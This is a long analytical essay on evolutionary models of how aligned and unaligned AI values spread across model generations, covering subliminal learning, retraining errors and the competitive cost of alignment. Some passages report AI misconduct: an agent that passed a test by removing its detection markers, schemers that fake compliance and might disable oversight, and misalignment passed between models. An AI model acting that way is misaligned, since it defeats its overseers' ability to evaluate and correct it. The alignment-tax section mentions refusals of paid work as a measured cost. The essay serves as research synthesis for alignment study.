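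Harré states this equation without deriving it. The cross terms follow from the Price equation if the individuals are human–AI pairs, and if a pair's fitness and performance are the sums of its members'. They don't follow if humans and AI agents count as separate individuals. For example, suppose a single firm is half human and half AI, every human has a performance of 1 and a fitness of 1, and every AI agent has a performance of 2 and a fitness of 1.5. Average performance rises from 1.5 to 1.6 as AI agents become a larger share of the firm. But every term in the extended equation is zero, because the humans don't differ from one another and neither do the AI agents. The equation therefore misses the replacement of people by AI, which is one of the main changes such a model should capture.

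The paper works out one result in full, about graduated sanctions. These are penalties that grow with repeated offences, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well. Harré adds them to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two cooperators each serve one year in jail, and two defectors each serve two. A lone defector goes free while the other player serves three. Under the sanction, a player who defects serves an extra λk years, where k is the number of times they have defected before and λ sets the severity.

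Against a cooperator, the penalty is now λk years for defecting and one year for cooperating. Against a defector, it is 2 + λk years for defecting and three for cooperating. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does once λk exceeds 1, which happens after three recorded defections if λ = 0.5. The result is sound, but it depends on the institution detecting and remembering defections, and it does not show whether firms that adopt such sanctions will outcompete firms that don't.

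For that step, Harré assumes that sets of rules spread between firms according to the replicator equation. A rule set's fitness is a weighted sum of human performance, AI performance and how well the two go together, minus the cost of running the rules. Good rules therefore spread if they aren't too expensive, but only because the formula defines fitness that way. Harré gives no values for the weights. The case studies, which include Amazon's automated scheduling and Maine's lobster fisheries, illustrate Ostrom's principles but don't measure any of the covariances. Harré lists how to measure the cross terms in real organisations as an open question.

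## What happens when values are copied imperfectly or successors are redesigned?

Even when selection favours aligned agents, many unaligned ones can remain because retraining keeps producing more. The *mutation rate*, μ, is the chance per generation that a successor does not keep its parent's value, and *copy fidelity* is 1 − μ. EleutherAI's model includes a similar rate, called leakage. Even a small mutation rate has a large effect when selection is weak.

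### The balance between selection and copying errors

Suppose customers prefer aligned agents, so that aligned agents have a fitness of 1 and unaligned ones a fitness of 1 − s. Suppose also that errors go only one way: aligned agents sometimes have unaligned successors, but never the reverse. The standard biological model, which Harris sets out before turning to AI, applies selection first and copying errors second. If u is the unaligned share, then

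next aligned share = (1 − u)(1 − μ) ÷ (1 − su)

where 1 − su is the population's average fitness. The aligned share stops changing when 1 − μ equals 1 − su, which gives

u = μ/s

The unaligned share settles where copying errors add unaligned agents as fast as selection removes them, which biologists call mutation–selection balance. With an error rate of μ = 0.01 and a selective advantage of s = 0.05 for aligned agents, that share is 20%. Halving the error rate or doubling the advantage would reduce it to 10%.

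Alignment disappears once μ reaches s, even though aligned agents still leave more successors than unaligned ones. An aligned agent leaves 1 − μ *aligned* successors, and if that is no more than the 1 − s successors an unaligned agent leaves, the aligned agents' share of the population falls.

The population takes many generations to reach this balance. If it starts out fully aligned, with the same μ and s, the unaligned share is about 8% after 10 generations and 18% after 50 generations, or 25 years if each generation lasts six months. An early audit could therefore find few unaligned agents and not show how large their share will eventually be.

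If alignment is a disadvantage, selection and one-way copying errors both reduce the aligned share, and the only equilibrium is zero. With s = 0.05 against alignment and perfect copying, the fall from 99% to 50% aligned took 90 generations. With a 1% error rate, it took 31. Most of the 90 generations pass while unaligned agents are still rare, and copying errors shorten that phase by continually adding new ones.

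### Values made of many parts

So far a value has been a single switch, which an agent either has or lacks. A real set of values is more like a long list, with entries for honesty, privacy, obeying a shutdown order and so on. Suppose the list has L parts, and each part has a chance ε of getting lost in each round of copying. The whole list then survives with probability (1 − ε)^L. If agents with the complete list are σ times as fit as all the others, they persist only while σ(1 − ε)^L is greater than 1, or

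L < ln σ ÷ −ln(1 − ε)

This limit is called the *error threshold* and comes from the chemist Manfred Eigen's 1971 work on the evolution of large biological molecules. With a fitness ratio of 1.5 and a 1% chance of each part being miscopied, selection can maintain only about 40 parts.

| Parts in the value | Chance that all survive one round | Share of agents with all parts, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
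| 10 | 90% | 71% |
| 20 | 82% | 45% |
| 30 | 74% | 22% |
| 40 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 41 | 66% | 0% |

Better copying raises the limit much more than stronger selection does, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the fitness ratio. Cutting the error to 0.1% per part allows 405 parts, while doubling the fitness ratio to 3 allows 109. If the complete list makes agents 5% fitter, the limit is four parts.

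The calculation assumes that an agent loses its whole advantage if it loses any one part. If instead each part multiplies fitness by its own factor, selection and error balance separately for each part. A part whose loss reduces an agent's fitness by 5% will be missing in 20% of agents, and a part whose loss reduces it by less than 1% will vanish. So the values that customers rarely notice would be lost first, and those may include the ones that matter most in an emergency. If all the parts have equal factors whose product is 1.5, the limit is still 40 parts.

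Copying errors can also let a less fit set of values take over. Suppose one set has a fitness of 1.5 but survives retraining only 60% of the time, while another has a fitness of 1.2 and survives 90% of the time. Multiplying fitness by survival rate gives 0.9 for the first set and 1.08 for the second, so the second takes over. Harris describes the biological version, "survival of the flattest", in which a population on a broad, low fitness peak outcompetes one on a tall, narrow peak because mutations reduce its fitness less. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this prediction.

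### How faithfully AI systems pass on traits

Copies of a model's weights are exact, so the mutation rate μ is effectively zero when developers only run more copies. Errors arise when developers fine-tune the model, distill it into another one or train a replacement. The mutation rate should therefore be measured per round of retraining rather than per copy, and a population can grow a thousandfold between releases without any mutation.

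The most direct measurements come from research on *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard everything except the numbers and train a "student" model on them, and the student often picks up the fondness for owls.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait through ten generations. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls. Each copy wrote numbers for an untreated copy of the same model, which in turn wrote numbers for the next. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in 100% of their answers, their first students in 55.6%, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untreated model never mentioned them in 300 answers.

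No single mutation rate fits these figures, because the trait lost 44% of its strength in the first step and then about 10% per step. A forecaster who assumed the first step's rate would continue would have predicted that 0.3% of answers would mention owls in generation ten, about a seventieth of the true figure. The 10% figure may understate the loss, because Vo and colleagues picked two of the three teachers for producing a lot of usable numbers. In another lineage, the teacher mostly wrote words, few of its answers passed the filter, and the trait died out.

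A trait can also be present without showing in behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation), the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, so a purely behavioural test would have put the copy fidelity at zero. But their internal activity was shifted in the owl-loving direction on every question. Adding a tenth-generation student's shift to the untreated model made it talk about owls, even without the system prompt.

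How much a student inherits depends heavily on how closely it is related to its teacher. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with many pairs of small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the training runs in which a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal rose in those runs.

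| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

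Unrelated models thus inherit something, but usually very little. Tang and colleagues also found that swapping teacher and student could greatly change how much was inherited, because some models transmit preferences well but acquire them badly. Across stages of a single model's training, a teacher factor multiplied by a student factor accounted for most of the variation. A population model could use the same product, with a separate factor for each parent and each successor, instead of one μ for all of them.

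Researchers dispute whether this channel matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training a small add-on to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) calls it a mystery why some traits transfer and others do not.

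In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied the copying of misalignment itself rather than a harmless trait such as a fondness for owls. They defined misalignment as coherent answers that are unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful. They fine-tuned Llama models to give such answers 83.3% of the time, then used them to train students, which started at 6.7%, on data that looked harmless. When the data consisted of general questions, the students ended up at 57.6% to 71.5%, depending on the training method, which closed between two thirds and 85% of the gap with the teacher. With mathematics problems, they reached only about 25% to 32%. How faithfully students copy the same teacher therefore depends heavily on the subject of the training data.

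Askin and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse, and aligned teachers made misaligned students almost as aligned as the original model. They suggest this direction was easier because the students had gone through extensive safety training before the experimenters misaligned them.

That result undermines the assumption of one-way errors. If unaligned agents have aligned successors at a rate ν, and alignment carries a disadvantage s, the aligned share settles at ν/s instead of zero (ignoring aligned agents that have unaligned successors). Restoring 1% of unaligned agents per generation against a 5% disadvantage would keep 20% of the population aligned, and restoring 5% would eventually align all of it. But restoration requires someone to identify the unaligned agents and still have access to an aligned teacher.

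Chains of retraining can also make models less safe or reliable without a bad teacher. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that models repeatedly trained on their own outputs, with only harmless cues added, gradually lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) derives something like an error threshold for chains in which each student is smaller than its teacher. Reliability and safety settle at stable values if the loss of parameters per generation stays below a critical level, and fade away if it is higher.

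*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared successive releases in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families and found that their measured values shifted and clustered more tightly over time, most of all between GPT-2 and GPT-5. Random copying errors would have scattered the values, so the tighter clustering suggests that training pushes them in a particular direction, which a single mutation rate can't represent.

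### Successors that AI systems design

Harris models an extreme case, in which programs design their own successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can settle into a balance. A program that designs its successor may instead produce one that barely resembles it, and the lineage is very unlikely ever to return to the old design. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree that grows in one direction. Each program has fixed probabilities of producing each of its possible successors. Humans cannot control these probabilities, but they control each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power to give it.

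Successors in this set-up need not be fitter than their parents. In the simplest tree, every program has exactly one possible successor, and fitness along the line can follow any sequence, including one that shrinks towards zero. Selection can't prevent this decline because there are never two programs to choose between. Harris points out that a capable AI could design a weaker successor as a step towards a much better one.

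Immediate fitness is therefore a poor guide to which programs will have descendants in the long run. Harris uses the *lineage exponent* instead. Start with one unit of a program, let Z(t) be the total amount of its descendants after t generations, and take

g = the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows

The lineage exponent is a lineage's average growth factor per generation over the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. B's lineage overtakes it in the eighth generation, and A's share then shrinks towards zero, because the lineage exponent is 1 for A and 1.2 for B. If B were the aligned program, anyone who measured s in the first generation would have concluded that alignment was dying out.

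A descendant's lineage exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because whatever the descendant produces also counts towards the ancestor's lineage. It can easily be lower, and later generations of that descendant's line can't recover the loss. In one of Harris's examples, every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit, and the size of the change halves with each generation. The original program has a fitness of 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. The fitter successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 2, but those of the less fit one can never exceed 1. The less fit branch dies out even if some of its members improve at every later step.

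Harris asks what would guarantee that fitness rises. The condition that works is "η-locking", which means that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing an exact copy of itself that will only ever produce further exact copies. If there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, the population's average fitness then converges to that limit. It isn't enough for every program to have a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. That guarantees only that the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest reachable fitness, which is a very low floor for η = 0.1, and average fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

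The proof compares growth rates. Locked copies with fitness f multiply by f each generation and lose nothing to redesign. Programs still redesigning themselves lose at least a fraction η of their successors to locking, so they can't sustain growth faster than 1 − η times the maximum. The fittest locked copies therefore outgrow them, however small η is.

In one example, the original program has a fitness of 2 and every redesign halves fitness. Without locking, average fitness falls to 0.06 after five generations. If 1% of each program's successors are locked copies, average fitness still drops at first, to about 0.4 in the third generation. But by the fifth, locked copies of the original make up 86% of the population, and average fitness is back at about 1.8.

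Keeping an old AI model in service alongside its successors is a rough form of locking. Harris assumes that a locked copy's fitness never changes, but an old model usually loses customers as better ones appear. His tree also does not include programs that merge, borrow each other's code or change their designs in response to what people do.

Locking preserves whatever attracts computing power, which may include deceiving the people who allocate it. Harris shows that if the expected benefit to humans depends smoothly on fitness, it converges to its value at the highest fitness, which may be good or bad. Even a good average is not very reassuring if one program can cause a catastrophe. If fitness has no upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing as a large part of the population, even with locking.

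### How learning and search change the speed

Harris's theorem establishes where fitness ends up but not how long it takes to get there. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* examines timing in a simpler model, comparing three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes. In each generation the environment is in one of two states. A different action succeeds in each state, and individuals that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. A lineage whose members always chose the same action would eventually die out, so a lineage grows fastest when the fraction of its members that choose an action equals the probability that the action will succeed.

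Suppose the probability that one of the actions succeeds rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one. In "Darwinian" adaptation, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population has to wait for the rare lineage to spread. The speed depends on that lineage's growth advantage,

Δ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081 per generation

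and on how rare it is at the start. Every further tenfold cut in its starting share adds about 28 generations. If nobody has the new behaviour, the population never adapts, because the model contains no mutation.

In "Lamarckian" adaptation, individuals also learn, and their successors inherit what they learned. Each generation closes a fixed fraction, λ, of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour. The long-run speed of adaptation depends only on λ, and a rare starting lineage is no longer an obstacle. Learning is faster than selection if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is about 8% here.

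"Agent-directed" adaptation adds a search step before learning. The agent generates n variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to ρ, and an outside evaluator keeps the best one. Lo and Zhao simulated all three kinds of adaptation with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, and counted the generations until the population had recovered 99% of the growth it lost when the environment changed.

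| Way of adapting | What sets the long-run speed | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Growth advantage of the better lineage | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Fraction of the gap closed by learning | 22 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant | Learning, number of variants, difficulty of the problem | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | The same | 3.9 |

Extra variants bring diminishing returns. With ρ = 0.5, even the best possible variant can close only half the gap, and a single variant already provides 44% of the speed that unlimited search would add. If each variant uses computing power, an agent that wants to adapt with little computation should therefore try only a modest number of variants, and fewer when the problem is harder.

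These speeds are somewhat optimistic because every new version in the model is better than the last, and only the size of the improvement is uncertain. Harris's programs, by contrast, can design successors worse than themselves.

The agent moves towards the best behaviour only if the evaluator has the right target. In Lo and Zhao's wrong-target case, the evaluator prefers some other behaviour, say 0.55 where the best is 0.6. Each variant then moves towards 0.55, the evaluator keeps whichever comes closest, and learning moves the agent in the same direction. The agent therefore approaches 0.55 exactly as quickly as it would have approached 0.6, and its scores from the evaluator keep improving. Going from one variant to ten makes the approach about 70% faster but leaves the final error unchanged.

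Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it.

Selection corrects the error very slowly here, because the best-behaving lineage has an advantage of only about 0.005 per generation over the one stuck at 0.55. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, if the best-behaving lineage starts as one in 10,000 of the population, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half. Smaller mistakes by the evaluator take longer to correct.

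"Best" in this model means only fastest-growing. Suppose people deliberately train agents towards a behaviour that benefits humans but slows growth somewhat. The mathematics is the same, except that selection now moves agents away from the behaviour the evaluator correctly favours. If people want a behaviour of 0.55 and the fastest-growing one is 0.6, training would reach 0.55 within a few generations, and rare competitors would take those 1,800 generations to undo it. If people want 0.4 instead, the competitors would take only about 114.

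## Are values selected directly, or do they spread with capabilities?

The calculations so far mostly assume that aligned behaviour itself raises or lowers fitness. But a value may be *neutral*, meaning that agents with and without it leave equally many successors on average. A value with no effect of its own can also spread if the systems that have it happen to be more capable, which biologists call *hitchhiking*.

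The aligned share could fall for any of these reasons, and the remedies differ. If alignment itself makes systems less competitive, someone has to offset that disadvantage. If the most capable systems merely happen to be unaligned, one very capable aligned system could reverse the trend. If the share fell by chance, there may be no trend to reverse.

### The case for neutrality

Agents with very different final goals may want the same things along the way. An AI that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to make paperclips both benefit from money, computing power and staying in operation. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) turns this into a premise about competition. It assumes, without claiming to prove, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about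 as much "flexible influence", meaning influence the group can later use for any purpose.

The assumption makes s zero in the replicator equation for as long as agents are competing. In the talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) imagines a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximizer. Both gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally build. Humans don't have to be competitive workers for this to succeed. Parents who hire a security guard for their children direct the guard's work without doing it themselves, and AI agents could likewise compete on people's behalf.

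Carlsmith also separates this question from races that hurt everyone. If two sides waste equal fractions of their resources on weapons, both end up with less, but the aligned side's share of what remains doesn't change.

Aligned agents can stay neutral in this way only if they put off helping anyone. An agent that gives humans 5% of its resources in every generation has an s of about 0.05 against a rival that reinvests everything, and after 50 generations its odds fall to 8% of their starting value. If it also reinvests everything, it keeps its share, but humans receive nothing for those 50 generations. Chassang's farmers who shared only when sharing was common had the same drawback. Under a behavioural definition of alignment, agents that put off helping would count as unaligned in the meantime.

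### Strategies that aligned agents can't copy

Some values affect what an agent does while it competes. Lo and Zhao, for instance, treat an agent's service to humans as directly reducing its replication. Carlsmith distinguishes the effort of giving an AI the intended values from the disadvantage of having those values. Better alignment techniques could eliminate that effort and still leave an agent that refuses to lie or steal competing with one that is willing to. Aligned agents may also have to protect people, and their opponents can threaten those people.

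Carlsmith's most extreme example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. A paperclip maximizer would agree to avoid such waste, since it needs the material for paperclips, but a locust has no reason to. Whether locusts would win depends on the physics of space colonization, which Carlsmith says he is unsure about.

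Agents that want their successors to share their values have to spend resources checking that they do. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors value can skip the checks, though its lineage would then lose its original values much faster. If checking used 3% of resources per generation, agents that check would fall from 99% to 50% of the population in about 150 generations, even if their values put them at no other disadvantage.

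In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user's mistakes will do worse than one free to pursue its goals without those mistakes. One common mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI would serve what people would want on reflection, including gaining influence while staying in control. Dai objected that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment. The broader reading makes the AI more competitive, but it also requires the AI to predict what people would want after more thought, which makes its deference harder to check.

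Christiano and Dai also disagreed about the importance of patience. Christiano thought that unaligned systems might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do. Such an advantage changes the starting odds but not s. For example, doubling the odds in favour of unaligned agents has the same effect as between 13 and 14 generations of selection at s = 0.05. Dai replied that even a single loss of that kind could forfeit much of the future's value.

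Neutrality is therefore most plausible for goals that an agent can act on later, and much less plausible for honesty, obedience or care for people, which restrict what an agent does every day.

### How a neutral value can hitchhike

The selection term of the Price equation shows how a value can change without affecting fitness. Give each system a capability score c and a value score v, and suppose that its fitness relative to the average is

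w/w̄ = 1 + β_c(c − c̄) + β_v(v − v̄)

The two β's are *selection gradients*. Each gives the change in relative fitness for one extra point of a trait when the other trait stays the same. Putting this fitness into the selection term gives

Δc̄ = Var(c)·β_c + Cov(c, v)·β_v

Δv̄ = Cov(c, v)·β_c + Var(v)·β_v

Together these lines are the two-trait version of the *breeder's equation*. Biologists write it as Δz̄ = Gβ, where G is the matrix of variances and covariances and β is the list of selection gradients. If successors only partly inherit the traits, G includes only the inherited part.

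A neutral value has β_v = 0, but its average still changes if it covaries with capability. In the following example, five model families each start with a fifth of the population.

| Family | Capability | Value score | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| D | 4 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| E | 5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Fitness rises by 0.1 for each point of capability and does not depend on the value score, so β_c = 0.1 and β_v = 0. The variance of capability is 2, and its covariance with the value score is −0.1. Average capability therefore rises by 0.2 in one generation, and the average value score falls by 0.01, from 0.70 to 0.69. Anyone who looked only at the value scores would think selection was acting against alignment.

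Customers could hold the average value score steady by rewarding alignment directly, but this would require β_v = 0.5. A family that scored 0.1 higher on values than an equally capable family would then have a fitness advantage of 0.05. Capability would also rise more slowly, at a rate of 0.15 instead of 0.2.

The covariance is a poor predictor of long-run change. Extrapolating the first generation's fall would give an average value score of 0.61 after nine generations. If the fitnesses stay fixed, the average falls to a minimum of about 0.66 around then and rises back to 0.70, because family E takes over and its score is 0.7.

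Hitchhiking is strong when there are few families. The correlation between capability and value score in the example is −0.5. If the two traits were unrelated, chance would typically produce a correlation with a magnitude of about 1/√(n − 1) among n families, which is 0.5 for five families and 0.1 for a hundred. So the small number of families is enough to explain a correlation like the one in the example.

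Copying a model keeps all its traits together, whereas sexual reproduction gradually breaks up accidental associations between genes. If a model family spreads because it writes better code, its attitudes to privacy, honesty and being shut down spread too. Merging models, or training one on another's outputs, could break up some of these combinations.

Harris shows that such a takeover can be complete among self-designing programs. If every program has a lineage exponent, and each generation has one program with a higher exponent than all the others, then all programs in the distant future descend from that one program, though redesign may have changed the lineage's values along the way.

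Heylighen would expect a more lasting connection between capability and values. He calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes that intelligence and values are entirely separate, whereas in living organisms they evolved together to support survival and growth. If he is right about AI too, adding more model families would not make the covariance disappear. But his evidence comes from organisms, and developers can change a model's stances by fine-tuning it, as Bhatia and colleagues did. At least some of the association among today's models is probably accidental.

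In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a value that changes only by hitchhiking. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a "true value" (its real effect on the world) and an "alignment signal" (how well it does on a test). Only the test affects which models reproduce. Eicher varied the correlation between the two and ran each setting 50 times. The final test scores were about the same at every correlation, but the average true value was −0.03 with no correlation and 0.40 with a perfect one, as the two-trait equation predicts.

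Selecting more strongly on the test mainly made the simulated population settle faster. The final true value stayed between 0.17 and 0.23 at every selection strength Eicher tried. Without new variants, stronger selection only picks out the best combination already present, together with whatever true value it has.

### Drift among a few families

A neutral value can also spread by luck. If nothing new enters, all surviving systems will eventually descend from one of the original families. If the families are equally large and none has an advantage, each has the same chance of being that ancestor. A neutral value's chance of taking over therefore equals its starting share. If one family in five is unaligned, the whole population has a 20% chance of ending up unaligned and an 80% chance of ending up aligned. The expected aligned share stays at 80% throughout.

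The Moran process, a standard model of chance in small populations, can combine drift with selection. At each step, one family is picked with a probability proportional to its fitness, and a copy of it replaces a family picked at random. If k of N families are unaligned and aligned families have a disadvantage of s, the chance that unaligned families take over is

[1 − (1 − s)^k] ÷ [1 − (1 − s)^N]

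The table uses s = 0.05 and starts with a fifth of the families unaligned.

| Independent families | N × s | Chance that unaligned families take over |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 43% |
| 500 | 25 | 99% |

Chance outweighs selection when N × s is well below one. With five families, a 5% disadvantage raises the risk only from 20% to 22%, and a 20% disadvantage raises it to 30%. An unaligned family's victory in a market of five would therefore be almost no evidence that alignment was a competitive disadvantage, since that victory would be nearly as likely if alignment had no effect on competition. More independent families would make the outcome less random, but that helps people only if selection favours alignment. In the table, selection works against alignment, so more families make the outcome worse.

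Here, N is the number of families that can succeed or fail independently, not the number of copies. The formula leaves out newcomers and retraining, either of which could bring back a value that had disappeared.

Eicher's simulations also show drift. When test scores had no correlation with true values, the final true values varied about twice as much from run to run as they did with a perfect correlation. They averaged close to zero, but individual populations ended up with better or worse values by chance.

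### Motives that produce the same behaviour

Training rewards what a system does, and different motives can lead to the same actions. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives would survive training. They model selection among *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern is fitter the more its resulting behaviour increases its influence over the system that developers deploy.

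Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, a second AI system that scores its work. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- A *schemer* wants something that being selected makes possible, such as long-term power, and earns reward in order to get there.
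- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower motives, such as passing tests and flattering the user, which together happen to earn full reward.

The motive developers intended usually does a little worse. If a test contains a mistake, an agent that sincerely tries to write correct code will fail it, while the other three will find a way to pass. Training therefore selects directly against the intended motive but is neutral among the other three.

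When motives are equally fit, their relative influence depends on how likely each was to form. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence updates a prior probability. The comparison is quite close, because the replicator equation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with shares as probabilities and fitness as the likelihood. Suppose the intended motive starts with 90% of the influence over a system's behaviour, a kludge with 6%, reward-seeking with 3% and scheming with 1%. If the intended motive has a 5% fitness disadvantage per round and the other three are equally fit, their shares after 50 rounds are 41%, 35%, 18% and 6%. Scheming's share has grown sixfold, but the ratio among the three rivals is still 6 to 3 to 1.

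The starting probabilities are hard to estimate. Mallen and Shlegeris note that schemers are favored because a vast range of long-term goals would lead to scheming. Reward-seeking takes less reasoning than scheming, because the system doesn't have to work out each time why reward serves some distant goal, and a kludge of habits may take even less. The human text that models first train on favors the intended motive. Many current models probably finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

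Tests before deployment can favor some of these motives over others. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an "honest test", developers credibly offer a system high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, which reveals its motive. A schemer that wants to be deployed has a reason to refuse, so the test could remove reward-seekers and make schemers a larger share of the remaining systems. Schemers can also be caught, for example if they mistake a trap for a real opportunity to seize power.

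Motives that were equivalent in training can have very different effects in deployment. A system that wants long-term power may try to disable oversight, whereas one with a set of coding habits probably won't. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) makes this point and also concedes that the model leaves out what happens when AI systems reflect on their own motives, which might be the main influence on those motives. The model also leaves out most of the cultural change that could occur once systems have lasting memories and communicate with one another.

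Even a value that directly affects fitness may look better or worse than it is when measured over a short period. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe an environment that rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. As in the model of Darwinian and Lamarckian adaptation, only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce, so a lineage split 80 to 20 between the two actions grows fastest in the long run. A lineage split 90 to 10 grows 12.5% more than that one in a task generation but only half as much in a conduct generation, so over a typical five generations, four task and one conduct, it loses about 20% of its relative size. Any four generations in a row have a 41% chance of all rewarding the task, and anyone who measured fitness only during such a run would conclude that following the rule was a handicap.

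### Which values competition leaves in place

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that competition produced human values in the first place. He was answering a common fear that hard competition among AI systems would eventually remove every value except the drive to grow. Plankton compete fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single kind has replaced the rest. One reason is that when a type becomes very common, others benefit from specializing against it, which reduces its advantage.

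Millidge applies the same reasoning to values. Groups that cooperate can beat individuals who don't, so selection favours affection and friendship, along with the anger that makes people punish cheats. Curiosity survives because animals have to explore. On this account, such values have a positive direct effect. They are at risk when there is no competition, because random drift mostly leads away from anything useful.

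The argument depends on conditions that AI systems may not meet. Millidge lists roughly equal power, gains from trade, good communication, and memories long enough for agents to acquire reputations. Agents also need a reason to rely on rules of thumb such as "don't steal". A system with enough computing power could work out each time whether stealing would benefit it. It might cooperate just as often, but it would not value cooperation for its own sake.

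An agent that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when the benefit ends, and one commenter on the talk argued that this is not real friendship, however long it lasts. Others doubted that the cooperation would include people, since humans cooperate very successfully with each other and other species have often fared badly. In reply, one participant accepted that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, and that cooperation among AI systems "doesn't have to involve humans".

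Millidge gives a good reason to expect AI systems to keep whatever values help them work with partners of similar power. But people would gain from those values only while they had enough power, or enough to offer, to count as partners, which is a serious limitation if alignment means benefiting humans. Millidge's suggestions include aligning as many AI systems as possible early on, so that they can band together against any that are not aligned, and connecting human brains to computers so that people can take part directly.

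## How large is the competitive cost of alignment?

Most of the examples so far gave aligned agents an illustrative 5% disadvantage per generation. Researchers have instead measured the *alignment tax*, the performance, money or customers lost by making a system aligned. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this tax to Askell and colleagues in 2021, who raised the possibility that safety-trained models are weaker than raw ones.

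The alignment tax can take several forms. A model may get fewer answers right after safety training. Aligning and checking it may use computing power or delay its release. It may refuse work that customers would have paid for. Customers may also leave because of the developer's restrictions, even if the model does their own work well.

### Lost capability

The clearest measurements come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared DirectRefusal, a dataset in which every response is a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, with SafeChain, in which the responses reason at length first.

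Before safety training, s1.1-32B gave harmful answers to 60% of harmful test questions. DirectRefusal cut that to 0.8% and SafeChain to 31%. But the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The DirectRefusal score is lower than the 40.8% the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason.

The tax varied a lot between models. SafeChain lowered the score of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by only one percentage point on the science test GPQA, though the model still answered 42% of the harmful questions. Huang and colleagues suspect the loss was small because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points and became no safer.

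Newer methods do much better. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train for safety and reasoning together and correct each training step where the two conflict. If g_s is the training gradient for safety and g_r the one for reasoning, they replace g_s with

g_s − [min(0, g_s·g_r) ÷ ‖g_r‖²] g_r

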